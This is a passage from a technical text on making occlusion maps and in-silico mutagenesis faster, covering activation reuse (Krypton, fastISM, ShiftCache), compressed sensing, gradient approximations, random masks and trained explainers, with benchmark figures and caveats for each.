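In interactive use, even a few minutes can be too long. Nakandala and colleagues give an example of an occlusion map that takes about six minutes on a CPU and one minute on a GPU, and they argue that such delays reduce the productivity of people waiting to make a diagnosis. More hardware would help, but a clinic may not be able to afford it, and a mobile device has no room for it. Their tool therefore also lets the user place the patch by hand. A radiologist who wants to know whether one spot on a scan affected the prediction needs only two forward passes, one with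 the spot visible and one with it covered.

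## Reusing computation that a perturbation leaves unchanged

A patch of 16 by 16 pixels covers about half a per cent of a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Altering the patch leaves the other pixels unchanged, along with the early activations that depend only on them. A program can therefore run the network once on the original, store the activations of every layer and, for each perturbation, recompute only those it can affect. The number of forward passes stays the same, but each pass takes less arithmetic and, apart from rounding, gives the same output. The program needs access to the network's layers, whereas ordinary occlusion needs only the network's inputs and outputs.

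### How the changed region grows

Suppose w neighbouring values change in the input to a convolutional layer. A filter overlaps at least one of them at w + (filter width) − 1 successive starting positions. If the filter moves several positions at a time, it stops at only some of these, so the width of the changed region in the layer's output is at most

(w + filter width − 1) / (filter stride), rounded up.

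Pooling windows follow the same rule. Rectifiers act on each value separately, so they do not widen the region.

Nair, Shrikumar and Kundaje, in *fastISM*, give an example based on Basset, the network that predicts DNA accessibility. A 1,000-letter sequence passes through filters of width 19, 11 and 7, each followed by pooling, and then through three dense (fully connected) layers. If one letter in the middle changes, the region grows as follows:

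| Layer | Calculation | Changed positions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Filters, width 19 | 1 + 18 | 19 of 1,000 | 1.9% |
| Pooling by 3 | (19 + 2)/3 | 7 of 333 | 2.1% |
| Filters, width 11 | 7 + 10 | 17 of 333 | 5.1% |
| Pooling by 4 | (17 + 3)/4 | 5 of 83 | 6.0% |
| Filters, width 7 | 5 + 6 | 11 of 83 | 13.3% |
| Pooling by 4 | (11 + 3)/4, rounded up | 4 of 20 | 20% |
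| Dense layers | | all | 100% |

The last pooling result is an upper limit because the changed region touches three or four pooling windows, depending on where it falls on the grid.

A full pass through this network takes about 271 million multiply-adds, 5 million of them in the dense layers. Nair and colleagues estimate that recomputing just the changed positions takes 15.5 million, a reduction of about 17 times. They count 12 and 8 changed positions in the second and third convolutional layers, but the table gives 17 and 11, which bring the total to 19.7 million and the reduction to nearly 14 times.

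The dense layers then account for a quarter of the remaining arithmetic. Even if the convolutional layers took no time, the dense layers would limit the saving to a factor of about 54.

### Reuse in occlusion maps

Nakandala and colleagues built Krypton, a tool that applies this idea to occlusion maps by treating them as a database problem. Databases often store the result of a query and update only the affected part when a few records change. In Krypton, each layer corresponds to a query, and the layer's stored activations correspond to the result.

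For each patch position, Krypton calculates which region of each layer will change. Recomputing that region also requires some of the unchanged values around it, because the filters at the region's edge extend beyond it. For example, if a patch 16 pixels wide passes through filters three pixels wide, the changed output is 18 pixels wide, and computing it requires input 20 pixels wide. Krypton copies this input area from the stored activations, pastes in the changed values and runs the layer on the result. Before a dense layer, it assembles the complete set of activations and runs the rest of the network normally.

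The changed region grows much further in an image classifier than in the DNA example. These are the widths for a 16-pixel patch in the middle of a photograph as it passes through VGG-16, whose 13 convolutional layers all have filters three pixels wide:

| Convolutional layers | Width of the layer | Width of the changed region | Changed share of the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 224 | 18, 20 | 0.6%, 0.8% |
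| 3–4 | 112 | 13, 15 | 1.3%, 1.8% |
| 5–7 | 56 | 10, 12, 14 | 3.2%, 4.6%, 6.3% |
| 8–10 | 28 | 10, 12, 14 | 13%, 18%, 25% |
| 11–13 | 14 | 10, 12, 14 | 51%, 73%, 100% |

Recomputing only the changed share of each layer would take about 2.2 billion multiply-adds per pass instead of 15 billion, nearly seven times fewer. The last six convolutional layers account for 87 per cent of the remaining arithmetic. A patch near the edge of the photograph changes fewer activations, so more of the computation can be reused.

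Nakandala and colleagues calculated the possible saving for nine common image classifiers. It was largest for VGG-16 and between two and three times for most of the others. Large filters and strides reduce the saving because the changed region covers a layer sooner. Larger images increase it because the same patch changes a smaller share of each layer.

### Batches and memory copies

Krypton can process many patch positions in one batch because they all use the same stored activations and their changed regions have the same size at a given layer. This also takes less memory than running full passes in batches, because the program stores one complete set of activations and only a small region for each patch position. With batches of 128, Nakandala and colleagues found that this reduced peak GPU memory by up to 58 per cent.

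Their first GPU version was nevertheless slower than running the whole network every time. It copied the regions for the patch positions out of the stored activations one at a time, which left most of the GPU's processing units idle. They fixed this with a custom GPU program, or kernel, that copies all the regions in parallel.

They tested Krypton with a 16-pixel patch and a stride of 4 on three classifiers, VGG16, ResNet18 and Inception3. The images came from three datasets, consisting of retinal scans, chest X-rays and ImageNet photographs. The comparison was with full passes in batches, on a desktop processor and on an Nvidia Titan X graphics card. Each figure is the number of times faster that Krypton was, so a figure below 1 means it was slower:

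| Network | Exact, CPU | Exact, GPU | Approximate, CPU | Approximate, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 13.8–34.5 | 8.6–16.0 |
| ResNet18 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.9–14.8 | 3.1–6.2 |
| Inception3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 3.7–8.0 | 2.3–4.5 |

The exact speed-ups do not depend on the dataset, because image content does not affect the size of the changed region. Nakandala and colleagues chose different approximation settings for each dataset, so the approximate speed-ups depend on which one is used.

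On the GPU, exact reuse made Inception3 slower, although it reduced the arithmetic. Inception3 repeatedly splits into parallel branches with filters of different sizes and then joins their outputs. A perturbation changes a region of a different size in each branch, so Krypton recomputes the smallest rectangle that contains them all, including some unchanged values. The branches also divide the work into many small operations, each with its own copying from memory, so the GPU, which is fast at large blocks of arithmetic, spent much of its time waiting for data. CPUs lose less time this way, so exact reuse helped all three networks more on the CPU. The absolute running times were still much lower on the GPU.

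The gain also shrinks when the user tests only a few patch positions, because the program still has to run the network on the original image and store its activations. If a radiologist places the patch by hand on one or two spots, ordinary forward passes are simpler and about as fast.

*Incremental and Approximate Computations for Accelerating Deep CNN Inference*, by Nakandala, Nagrecha and colleagues, describes a later version that accepts any convolutional network written in PyTorch and also works on time series. It also extends the method to videos from fixed cameras, such as wildlife cameras. An animal crossing a still background changes the picture much as an occlusion patch does, so the program can reuse the activations for the background.

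### Limiting the growth of the region

The approximate results in the table combine exact reuse with two shortcuts. One limits the recomputed region to a chosen fraction of a layer's width. Outside that region, Krypton keeps the stored activations from the original image, even though the patch would have altered them slightly.

This works because a perturbation usually affects the middle of the region more than its edges. Take one changed value that passes through three layers of filters, each three values wide. It can reach seven values in the last layer, but by different numbers of routes:

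1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

Keeping only the middle five values preserves 25 of the 27 routes. If all the weights are equal, the numbers of routes approach a bell curve as the layers increase. The region that receives most of the effect then grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full region grows linearly. But a trained network's weights are not equal, and a large weight near the edge can make a discarded route important, so the error has to be measured for each network.

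Nakandala and colleagues compared approximate maps with exact ones using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which estimates how alike two pictures look to a person and equals 1 for identical pictures. They did this for 30 sample images at several limits and fitted a curve relating the limit to the similarity. The user then asks for a similarity, such as 0.9, and Krypton selects the lowest limit that should achieve it. For the retinal scans, the selected limit was 0.5 of the layer's width for VGG16, 0.7 for ResNet18 and 0.9 for Inception3. The similarity exceeded the target in 80 per cent of cases and never fell more than 0.1 below it.

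That guarantee is reasonable for someone who will only look at the map, but weaker for someone who will rank regions or compare scores between patients, because two maps can look alike while their highest-scoring patches differ. Before using approximate scores for these purposes, it is worth checking on a few images that the exact maps give the same ranking.

### A coarse scan followed by a fine one

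Krypton's other shortcut reduces the number of patch positions. It first makes a coarse map with a large stride, S₁, and selects the fraction r of the image where the probability fell most. It then uses the original stride, S₂, only in those areas.

A complete scan of an image with area A takes about A/S₂² passes. The two-stage version takes A/S₁² for the coarse scan and rA/S₂² for the fine one, so the speed-up is

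S₁² / (S₂² + r·S₁²).

With S₁ = 16, S₂ = 4 and r = 0.25, the speed-up is 256/(16 + 64) = 3.2. Counting actual patch positions on a 224-pixel image, the coarse scan takes 14² = 196 passes and a quarter of the fine scan takes about 702, for a total of about 898 instead of 2,809. The speed-up cannot exceed 1/r, or 4 here, at any coarse stride, because a quarter of the fine scan must still be run.

Nakandala and colleagues set r according to how much of the image they expected to matter. They used 0.1 for retinal scans, where signs of disease are usually small, 0.4 for chest X-rays and 0.25 for ImageNet. They then chose the coarse stride to make this step five times faster for the retinal scans, two times for the X-rays and three times for ImageNet. The overall speed-up was largest for VGG16 on the retinal scans, at 34.5 times on the CPU and 16 on the GPU, with the limit on the region's growth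 set for a target similarity of 0.9. On the CPU, exact reuse contributed a factor of 5.4 and the coarse scan a factor of about 5, or 27 combined, so limiting the region's growth contributed only a further factor of about 1.3.

The coarse scan can miss a small lesion on the border between two patches. With a 16-pixel patch and a stride of 16, no patch fully hides such a lesion, so the fine scan may not cover it. Krypton also selects the areas where the probability falls most, so evidence against the class appears only at the coarse resolution. Selecting areas by the size of the change, regardless of its sign, would let the fine scan cover this evidence too.

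### Reuse in DNA sequences

fastISM, the program for in-silico mutagenesis, uses the same principle. Nair and colleagues presented it in 2020 and published it in a journal in 2022. Their *Supplementary Methods* (2020) describe the procedure:

1. Divide the network into blocks, each consisting of a convolutional layer and the rectifier, normalisation and pooling that follow it.
2. Run the original sequence and store the activations at the end of each block.
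3. Change one letter. For each block, take the changed stretch together with the stored values it needs on either side, and compute only the changed part of the output.
4. On reaching a dense layer, paste the changed stretch into the complete stored output of the previous block, and run the rest of the network in full.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other letters and positions.

They timed it on an Nvidia P100 with three networks. Basset has three convolutional layers, and Factorized Basset replaces them with nine that have narrower filters. BPNet predicts a protein's binding at every position in the sequence. The times are in seconds for 100 sequences, with all three substitutions at every position:

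| Network | Sequence length | Standard mutagenesis | fastISM | Speed-up | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basset | 1,000 | 27.4 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 2.3 |
| Basset | 2,000 | 100.4 | 6.5 | 15.4 | 4.6 |
| Factorized Basset | 1,000 | 69.0 | 5.5 | 12.6 | 4.8 |
| Factorized Basset | 2,000 | 262.2 | 18.0 | 14.5 | 9.5 |
| BPNet | 1,000 | 46.1 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 4,399 |
| BPNet | 2,000 | 174.0 | 81.5 | 2.1 | 12,440 |

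For both versions of Basset, mutagenesis with reuse takes at most about twice as long as integrated gradients with 50 points. The saving grows with sequence length because one mutation changes the same number of positions however long the sequence is. Doubling the length made standard mutagenesis with Basset 3.7 times slower but fastISM only 2.4 times slower.

BPNet gains much less because its filters are dilated, meaning they combine positions that are spaced apart. The spacing doubles with each layer, from 2 to 512. If each filter has three weights, the first eight dilated layers widen the changed region by 2 × (2 + 4 + … + 256) = 1,020 positions, more than the length of the shorter sequences. After those layers, a mutation in the middle of such a sequence can affect every position. But BPNet also has an output for every position, which multiplies the work for integrated gradients, so fastISM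 is still about 150 times faster than integrated gradients despite its modest speed-up.

### Large batches

These speed-ups depend on processing many sequences at once. fastISM fills each batch with different sequences mutated at the same position, so it can cut the same slice from each one's stored activations. With small batches, slicing and pasting take up much of the time saved. Nair and colleagues tried batches of between 64 and 4,096 sequences and reported the best time for each method. Schreiber, Nair and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accelerating in silico saturation mutagenesis using compressed sensing* that fastISM doesn't change the number of forward passes, so in practice it needs large batches to be faster.

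Using fastISM may therefore save little time on a single sequence, but standard mutagenesis took less than three seconds per sequence on average even in the slowest of these tests. The speedup matters for thousands of sequences, which also make large batches easy to fill. Krypton fills its batches with different patch positions from one image, so it doesn't need many images to fill them.

Errors in this kind of program are easy to overlook because a misplaced slice still produces a plausible map. By default, fastISM compares its output with that of standard mutagenesis on a few sequences before it starts. A similar program for images should include the same check. According to its *Quickstart*, fastISM supports only the most common layers, so an unusual network may need custom code.

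### Why a single letter saves more than a patch

The smaller size of a letter compared with a patch explains only a small part of why mutagenesis gains more than occlusion. For VGG-16, the same calculation gives a saving of about 9 times when a single pixel of a photograph is covered, compared with 7 times for a 16-pixel patch. The saving increases only slightly because, after 13 convolutional layers and the pooling between them, even one pixel affects up to 13 of the 14 positions along each side of the last convolutional layer.

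The number of layers matters more. In Basset, a mutation passes through only three convolutional layers, and most of the arithmetic is in layers where the changed share is still about 5 per cent. In VGG-16, nearly 40 per cent of the arithmetic is in the last six convolutional layers, where the share rises from 13 to 100 per cent. In BPNet, even changing only a single letter saves little computation once the filters reach across the whole sequence.

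Reuse also works best when a perturbation changes one compact region. LIME and Shapley values hide many scattered parts of an image at once, and the regions they change soon merge to cover whole layers. Prediction difference analysis is better suited to reuse because all ten sampled replacements at each position change the same small patch, so a program could reuse the stored activations for all of them.

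### Dense layers and attention

The saving ends at a dense layer because each unit takes a weighted sum of all the activations below it, so one changed activation can alter every unit. This adds little computation in most convolutional networks, where dense layers come last and account for a small part of the arithmetic. An implementation could still save some work in the first dense layer by adding the weighted changes to the stored sum from before the rectifier, which would give the same result as recomputing the sum. fastISM instead recomputes the whole layer.

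Attention is a bigger obstacle to reuse. In an attention layer, the new value at each position is an average over all positions, with weights that depend on the content. Changing one position can therefore alter all the others, including the weights between them. A transformer consists largely of such layers, so usually nothing after the first one can be copied exactly.

Recent DNA models such as Enformer, Borzoi and AlphaGenome use a convolutional encoder to shorten the sequence, then a transformer to combine information from distant parts of it. Only the encoder's computation can be reused. If the encoder accounts for a share p of the total computation, reuse can speed up the model by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p), however few of the encoder's activations a mutation changes.

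In *ShiftCache*, Barazandeh, Banka and Lugo-Martinez (2026) measured how much this limit matters when scoring insertions and deletions, which are harder to handle than substitutions because they move all the letters that follow. AlphaGenome's encoder repeatedly pools neighbouring positions in pairs. If the sequence ABCDEF loses its first letter, the pairs AB, CD, EF become BC, DE and so on, so the stored results no longer apply even though the remaining letters are the same.

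They solve this by running the encoder once on the original sequence shifted by the length of the deletion. The shifted copy's pairs match those of the mutated sequence beyond the deletion, and every deletion of the same length can use the same copy. A scan of 512 deletions, each of one to four letters, needs only four shifted copies. For a sequence of 131,000 letters, AlphaGenome's encoder produces 1,024 positions, and a short insertion or deletion leaves only about nine of them to recompute.

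These are the speed-ups over a program that already avoids running the same sequence twice. The encoder's share is of running time for AlphaGenome and of arithmetic for the other two:

| Model | Encoder's share | Limit on the speed-up | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome, 131,000 letters | about 90% | about 8.6 | 4.5–6.5 |
| Enformer | 78% | about 4.5 | 2.2–2.6 |
| Borzoi | 54% | about 2.2 | 1.7–1.9 |

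Measured speed-ups were larger for models whose encoder takes a larger share of the computation, as the formula predicts. In the AlphaGenome test with 256 insertions and deletions from real genomes, the running time fell from 81 to 18 seconds, and the transformer took about half of the remaining time. With sequences of 524,000 letters, the speed-up was only 3.5- to 5.1-fold, which Barazandeh and colleagues attribute to the transformer taking a larger share of each pass.

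They also adapted fastISM's layer-by-layer reuse to insertions and deletions. The adapted version took 39 seconds on the same test, because it can reuse only the first level of the encoder after an odd-length shift. But it was faster than ShiftCache when the insertions had so many different lengths that only one or two could share each shifted copy.

The speed-up shrinks or disappears in other settings. When each mutation had its own sequence window centred on it, ShiftCache was only 1.36 times faster. With 32 mutations scattered across one sequence, ShiftCache on its default settings was half as fast as running the whole model, because it built many shifted copies that few sequences could use. It also gave no speed-up for individual people's genomes, whose variants are dense enough to affect most of the encoder's output. It does not yet support AlphaGenome's official gene-level scores, which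 depend on activations from every level of the encoder.

Reuse can also change the last digits of the output. On one GPU, about five in a million output values differed from those of a full pass by more than the tolerance of roughly 0.00001. This is probably because the software adds numbers in a different order for short and long sequences. The differences are harmless for most purposes, but the smallest scores may be rounding errors, as with 16-bit arithmetic.

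Extending reuse to the transformer currently requires changing the model or accepting approximate results. Barazandeh and colleagues cite a 2023 transformer that can update its output exactly after an edit, but the model must first be modified and retrained, so this approach cannot explain the predictions of a model already in use. They also cite a method for video that recomputes only the positions that have changed significantly. It leaves the model's weights unchanged but ignores small changes, which may be what the experimenter wants to measure in a mutation scan.

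## Approximating the map with fewer forward passes

Reusing activations makes each forward pass shorter but leaves the number of passes unchanged. Reducing that number requires calculating many scores from a few measurements, which depends on an assumption about the network, such as that its output changes in proportion to its input. If the assumption is wrong, the map will also be wrong, though it may still look plausible.

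### Measuring many mutations together

Compressed sensing is a technique from signal processing that recovers a long list of values, most of them zero, from a few measurements of their weighted sums. Suppose a sequence has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and only one of them affects the output. Testing them separately takes eight measurements, but if effects add up, four measurements of groups are enough:

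| Positions altered together | Change in output |
|---|---|
| All eight | −6 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | −6 |
| 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | −6 |

The first row gives the size of the effect. The second and third rows narrow its position to 4 or 5, and the last row leaves only 5. Since each extra group halves the number of candidates, 1,024 positions would take 11 measurements.

This works because seven of the eight effects are zero. If positions 2 and 5 each had an effect of −6, the first measurement would be −12 and the other three −6. The pairs 3 and 4, 1 and 6, and 0 and 7 would give the same results, so telling the pairs apart would take more measurements. In general, the number of measurements needed grows in proportion to the number of non-zero effects, but only with the logarithm of the number of positions. Practical versions mix all the positions with random weights and look for the solution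 with the smallest total effect.

Mutating many letters at once and recording the final output would not work reliably, because the effects of mutations on a deep network do not simply add up. Yuzu, the program that Schreiber and colleagues developed, therefore pools the mutations separately at each convolutional layer. Before the rectifier, a convolution is linear, so the changes in its output do add up. Yuzu works through the network as follows:

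1. For each mutated sequence, take the difference between its input to the layer and the original sequence's input.
2. Mix these differences with random weights to make a small set of "probes".
3. Run the convolution on the probes.
4. Solve the resulting equations for the change that each mutation makes to the layer's output.
5. At a rectifier or pooling step, add the original values back, apply the step to each mutated version and subtract the new original values.

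If the first layer's filters are seven letters wide, each output position depends on seven letters, so only 21 of the possible mutations can change it. Yuzu identifies these mutations in advance, then solves for only 21 unknown values at each position. This takes slightly more than 21 probes, instead of the 3,000 mutated versions of a 1,000-letter sequence. A longer sequence needs longer probes but not more of them, so the work in these layers grows in proportion to the length instead of its square.

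With enough probes, the scores match those of full mutagenesis apart from rounding. Schreiber and colleagues tested six networks and found that 5 to 10 per cent more probes than unknowns gave nearly perfect correlations. With too few probes, the errors were large. For DeepSEA, the correlation remained reasonable even then, but the scores were on the wrong scale, which is a reason to check the size of the errors as well as the correlation.

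For a single convolutional layer, Yuzu's speed-up reached 1,487 times with filters one letter wide and 95 times with filters 21 letters wide, not counting the time to move data to and from the graphics card. For several complete networks, it was more than tenfold. Unlike fastISM, Yuzu was faster than standard mutagenesis even with one sequence at a time. At the largest batch sizes, fastISM was about as fast as Yuzu on Basset and BPNet. Yuzu is therefore most useful to someone exploring a few sequences interactively.

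Yuzu saves less computation as a mutation's effects spread across more of the sequence. Once they cover all of it, Yuzu has to run the remaining layers in full for every mutation. Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, found it ten times faster than standard mutagenesis on a network with three convolutional layers but only five times faster on one with eight. They could not run it on sequences longer than 2,000 letters with their graphics card.

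### Estimating every mutation from one gradient

Sasse and colleagues' own method estimates the whole table of mutation effects from one forward and one backward pass. It applies the gradient's linear approximation, also called the first-order Taylor approximation, to each mutation. A mutation at position i changes the original letter a's entry in the input grid from 1 to 0 and the new letter b's entry from 0 to 1. If g is the gradient at the original sequence, the estimated effect is therefore

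Δ(i, b) ≈ g(i, b) − g(i, a).

Suppose the original letter is A and the gradients at that position are 0.5 for A, −0.1 for C, 0.2 for G and 1.1 for T. The estimated effects are −0.6 for a change to C, −0.3 for G and +0.6 for T. Gradient times input, a common shortcut, would give only the 0.5, which suggests that A strongly supports the output. The mean-centred score is 0.5 minus the average of the four gradients, or 0.075, which shows that A supports the output only slightly more than the average letter does.

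Sasse and colleagues tested the approximation on a network that predicts the accessibility of 251-letter stretches of DNA in 81 types of mouse immune cell. Across 9,158 stretches from a chromosome left out of training, the approximate maps had an average correlation of 0.7 with those from full mutagenesis, and the correlation was at least 0.6 for 87 per cent of the maps.

| Test | Full mutagenesis | Taylor approximation |
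|---|---|---|
| 10 sequences of 251 letters | 3.3 s | 0.13 s |
| 10 sequences of 1,000 letters | 22 s | 0.15 s |
| 10 sequences of 20,000 letters | 6,127 s | 0.75 s |
| 1,000 sequences of 1,000 letters | 2,383 s | 10.6 s |

The full mutagenesis runs used batches of only 20. Larger batches would probably reduce the saving, but it would still be very large for long sequences.

A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variation in the true scores unexplained. Sasse and colleagues defend it by noting that when they trained the same network twice from different random starting points, the two full mutagenesis maps had a correlation of only 0.58. The argument is fair if the aim is to learn about the cell, because the choice of network then adds more uncertainty than the approximation does. It is weaker if the aim is to explain one particular network, because full mutagenesis describes that network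 exactly.

The approximation fails where the output does not change linearly between the two letters. For example, it misses any mutation that would switch on an inactive rectified unit. Agreement was lowest, at 0.61, for a version of the network with standard rectifiers throughout. Some motifs also appeared in the approximate maps but not in the full ones.

More worryingly, the approximation can get worse as the network gets better. Sasse and colleagues followed both during training:

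| Rounds of training | Correlation of predictions with measured accessibility | Correlation of approximation with full mutagenesis |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 11 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.34 | 0.71 |

They suggest that the network first learns simple additive effects, which a gradient describes well, and only later learns how letters interact. Networks trained on less data were also easier to approximate, but they predicted accessibility less accurately.

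*Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* found a similar pattern in networks that distinguish protein-coding RNAs from non-coding ones. The approximations were much worse for the more accurate of two networks. The study also tried a gradient method that needs more computation. For each of the four letters, it moves the input part of the way towards a sequence of that letter alone, such as all G, and averages the gradients along the path. With eight steps per letter, this takes 32 forward and 32 backward passes, whatever the length of the RNA. The results agreed with full mutagenesis better than the Taylor approximation did.

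For the more accurate network, averaging the maps by position over many RNAs partly cancelled out the errors. The averaged profiles had a correlation with those from full mutagenesis of 0.83 for coding RNAs and 0.97 for non-coding ones. Processing about 52,000 RNAs took slightly more than a day on one graphics card, and the researchers estimated that full mutagenesis would have taken 7 to 22 times as long. Gradient estimates are therefore better suited to finding patterns across a large collection than to judging one mutation in one sequence.

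A sensible compromise is to use the Taylor approximation to select positions and then run the model on every mutation at those positions. Testing the top 50 positions in a 1,000-letter sequence takes 150 forward passes instead of 3,000. Also testing some randomly chosen positions gives an estimate of how many important mutations the approximation missed.

### One average patch instead of ten samples

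*Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* proposes reversing the steps of prediction difference analysis by averaging the possible replacements for each patch first, then running the network once on the result. The average patch is the conditional mean of the normal distribution, which Zintgraf and colleagues' formula already provides, so no sampling is needed. For a 224-pixel image with a 10-pixel patch and a stride of 1, this reduces the number of passes from 462,250 to 46,225.

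For a linear layer, averaging the inputs over the replacements before applying the layer gives the same answer as averaging the outputs afterwards. For a rectifier, averaging first introduces an error. If a unit's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after the rectifier is about 0.4, but rectifying the average input gives 0. The error almost disappears when the mean is far from zero relative to the standard deviation, because the unit then stays on or off for nearly every replacement.

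Averaging before the softmax is another approximation, because it averages logits instead of probabilities. If the earlier dog example had only two classes, this would lower the score from 2.58 to 2.50 bits.

To measure the total error, the study compared AlexNet's output for the average patch with its average output for 500 sampled patches, using one patch location in each of 200 images. The difference was very close to zero for more than half of the images. But errors can accumulate over many layers, and the study checked the maps from the much deeper VGG-16 only by visual inspection.

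The new method was about ten times faster than the original on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, and its maps looked less noisy. In a photograph of a woman in a swimsuit, the original method scored a stretch of wall highest. The wall stood out again when the experimenters replaced the exact average patch with an average of ten samples, so its high score probably came from drawing too few samples. This suggests that ten samples are not always enough, although Zintgraf and colleagues saw no significant difference with more samples.

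The average of several plausible patches may not be plausible. If a patch is equally likely to be black or white, the average is grey, a colour that might never occur there. The normal distribution's average is also usually smooth, so the resulting map is close to an occlusion map made with a blurred fill that matches the surroundings. It shares the weaknesses of blur, including misleading scores when the network responds to smooth patches.

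A further simplification also uses the Taylor approximation, multiplying the gradient at each pixel by the difference between the pixel and its predicted value and adding up the products over the patch. This takes one forward and one backward pass for the entire map, but the results in the study were too noisy to be very useful.

### Averaging over random masks

A sliding patch hides one small area at a time. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) instead hides about half of the image at random, runs the network on the result, and repeats this thousands of times. A pixel's score is roughly the average output over all the masks that kept it visible. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

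RISE makes each mask by switching the cells of a 7-by-7 grid on or off at random. It then enlarges the grid to cover the image, with smooth transitions between cells, and shifts it by a random amount. The RISE experiments used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Each mask takes one forward pass, so both networks needed more than the 2,809 passes for an occlusion map with a stride of 4, but far fewer than the 43,681 for a stride of 1. The experimenter can also stop at any time and use the masks tested so far.

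The map is noisy because the other pixels each mask hides also affect the output. Suppose the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and each of 4,000 masks keeps a given pixel with a probability of one half. About 2,000 outputs then contribute to the pixel's average, and its standard error is 0.2/√2,000, or 0.0045. A feature whose presence raises the average output by 0.01 would be hard to distinguish from noise. Halving the standard error would take 16,000 masks.

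The usual formula adds noise by dividing by the expected number of masks that keep a pixel instead of the actual number. With 4,000 masks, the actual number typically differs from the expected 2,000 by about 32, or 1.6 per cent. If the average output is 0.3, this changes the score by about 0.005, as much as the original error. Dividing by each pixel's actual count removes this noise without more forward passes.

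A pixel with no influence scores the average output over all masks, not zero, so only differences between scores matter. Unlike single-patch occlusion, random masks can reveal duplicate features. Suppose either of two features is enough to raise an output from 0 to 1. Covering one alone has no effect. But if random masks keep each feature independently half the time, the output averages 0.75 over all masks and is always 1 when a given feature is kept, so that feature scores 0.25 above the average. If both features are necessary, the output averages 0.25 over all masks and 0.5 when a given feature is kept. The difference is again 0.25, so, as with Shapley values, these differences alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

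The method's main assumption is that the network responds sensibly to half-hidden images, and missingness bias casts doubt on this. The problem may be less severe with smooth masks, since the black patches that Jain and colleagues used were smaller and had sharper edges. Using more masks cannot correct it, because averaging removes random noise but not a consistent response to the masks themselves.

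### Searching for a single mask

The search by Fong and Vedaldi for the smallest mask that suppresses a class replaces the scan with an optimisation. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each cell, where 1 keeps the image unchanged and 0 removes it. The search minimises the sum of three terms:

- the total amount of image removed, multiplied by 0.0001
- a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring cells, multiplied by 0.01
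- the probability of the class after applying the mask, averaged over small random shifts

The mask for GoogLeNet had 28 by 28 cells and was enlarged to fit the photograph. Fully removing one of the 784 cells adds 0.0001 to the first term, so, ignoring the smoothness penalty, it is worthwhile only if it lowers the class probability by more than that. These settings therefore affect the size of the highlighted region.

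The search starts from a small circle in the centre and takes 300 steps. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so the search takes the equivalent of about 600 forward passes, roughly a fifth of the 2,809 needed for the occlusion map. Unlike occlusion, the search requires gradients, and its steps can't run in parallel because each depends on the one before.

The result is also a different kind of explanation, because it identifies one region whose removal is enough to suppress the class and does not measure the effect of each patch separately. If the picture contains two features that are each sufficient for the class, the search has to remove both. Fong and Vedaldi also describe the reverse search, for the smallest region that preserves the class. That search needs to keep only one of the two features, and which one it keeps may depend on the starting point.

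A user can check a mask by applying it to the image and running the network. In a photograph of a truck, Fong and Vedaldi covered a box chosen from their mask, and the probability of "truck" fell sharply. Covering the rear bumper, which another explanation method had highlighted, raised it from 0.717 to 0.850. This check confirms that the change lowers the class probability, but the drop could come from an artefact the change created rather than from the evidence it removed, so the check is worth repeating with a different fill.

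### Training a second network to explain the first

Someone who needs many maps can train another network to produce them. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) trained a network to draw a mask in a single forward pass. The training rewards small, smooth masks that keep enough of the image for the classifier to recognise the object and leave too little evidence in the rest for it to do so. This resembles Fong and Vedaldi's search, but the network learns from many images and can then draw masks for new ones.

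*FastSHAP*, by Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), trains a network, called the explainer, to estimate Shapley values. During training, the method hides random sets of features and compares the classifier's output with the sum of the explainer's estimates for the features still visible. Adjusting the explainer to reduce the difference brings its estimates closer to the Shapley values, so the experimenter never has to calculate the true values for the training images.

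Training an explainer can take more computation than the occlusion scans it replaces. If training uses a million images once, and each takes the equivalent of four forward passes, the total is 4 million passes, enough for about 1,400 occlusion maps of 2,809 passes each. With ten rounds of training, the explainer would have to replace about 14,000 maps to break even. It is therefore worth considering for live video or a very large collection, but not for a few dozen photographs.

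The explainer can introduce errors of its own. It may learn that dog classifiers usually rely on faces and highlight the face in every photograph, even one where the classifier relied on a watermark. This risk is greatest for unusual images, which are often the ones that most need explaining. Any change to the classifier also requires checking the explainer again and possibly retraining it. Comparing the explainer's maps with full occlusion maps on two samples, one random and one of unusual images, would show how often it is wrong.

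### Passes, access and risks

The numbers below are for either a DNA sequence of 1,000 letters, for which full mutagenesis takes 3,000 forward passes, or a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Method | Passes for one map | Access needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing (Yuzu) | A few probes per convolutional layer; later dense layers run for all 3,000 variants | The network's layers | Little saving if mutations affect most of the sequence |
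| Taylor approximation | 1 forward, 1 backward | Gradients | Misses interactions and thresholds |
| Gradients averaged towards each letter | 32 forward, 32 backward | Gradients | Poor agreement for some networks |
| Prediction difference analysis with an average patch | 46,225 | Outputs only | The average patch may be unrealistic |
| Random masks (RISE) | 4,000–8,000 | Outputs only | Noise, and responses to half-hidden images |
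| Optimised mask | 300 forward, 300 backward | Gradients | The mask may exploit an artefact |
| Trained mask network | 1, after training | Gradients during training | Wrong explanations for unusual images |
| FastSHAP | 1, after training | Outputs only | Inaccurate Shapley values for unusual images |

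## Checking whether a map is faithful to the network

People use attribution maps to support claims that the network responds to the highlighted region, that the region contains the object, or that a user should trust the prediction. A map is faithful if it correctly shows what the network responds to. An unfaithful map can still outline the object or convince a user to trust the prediction.

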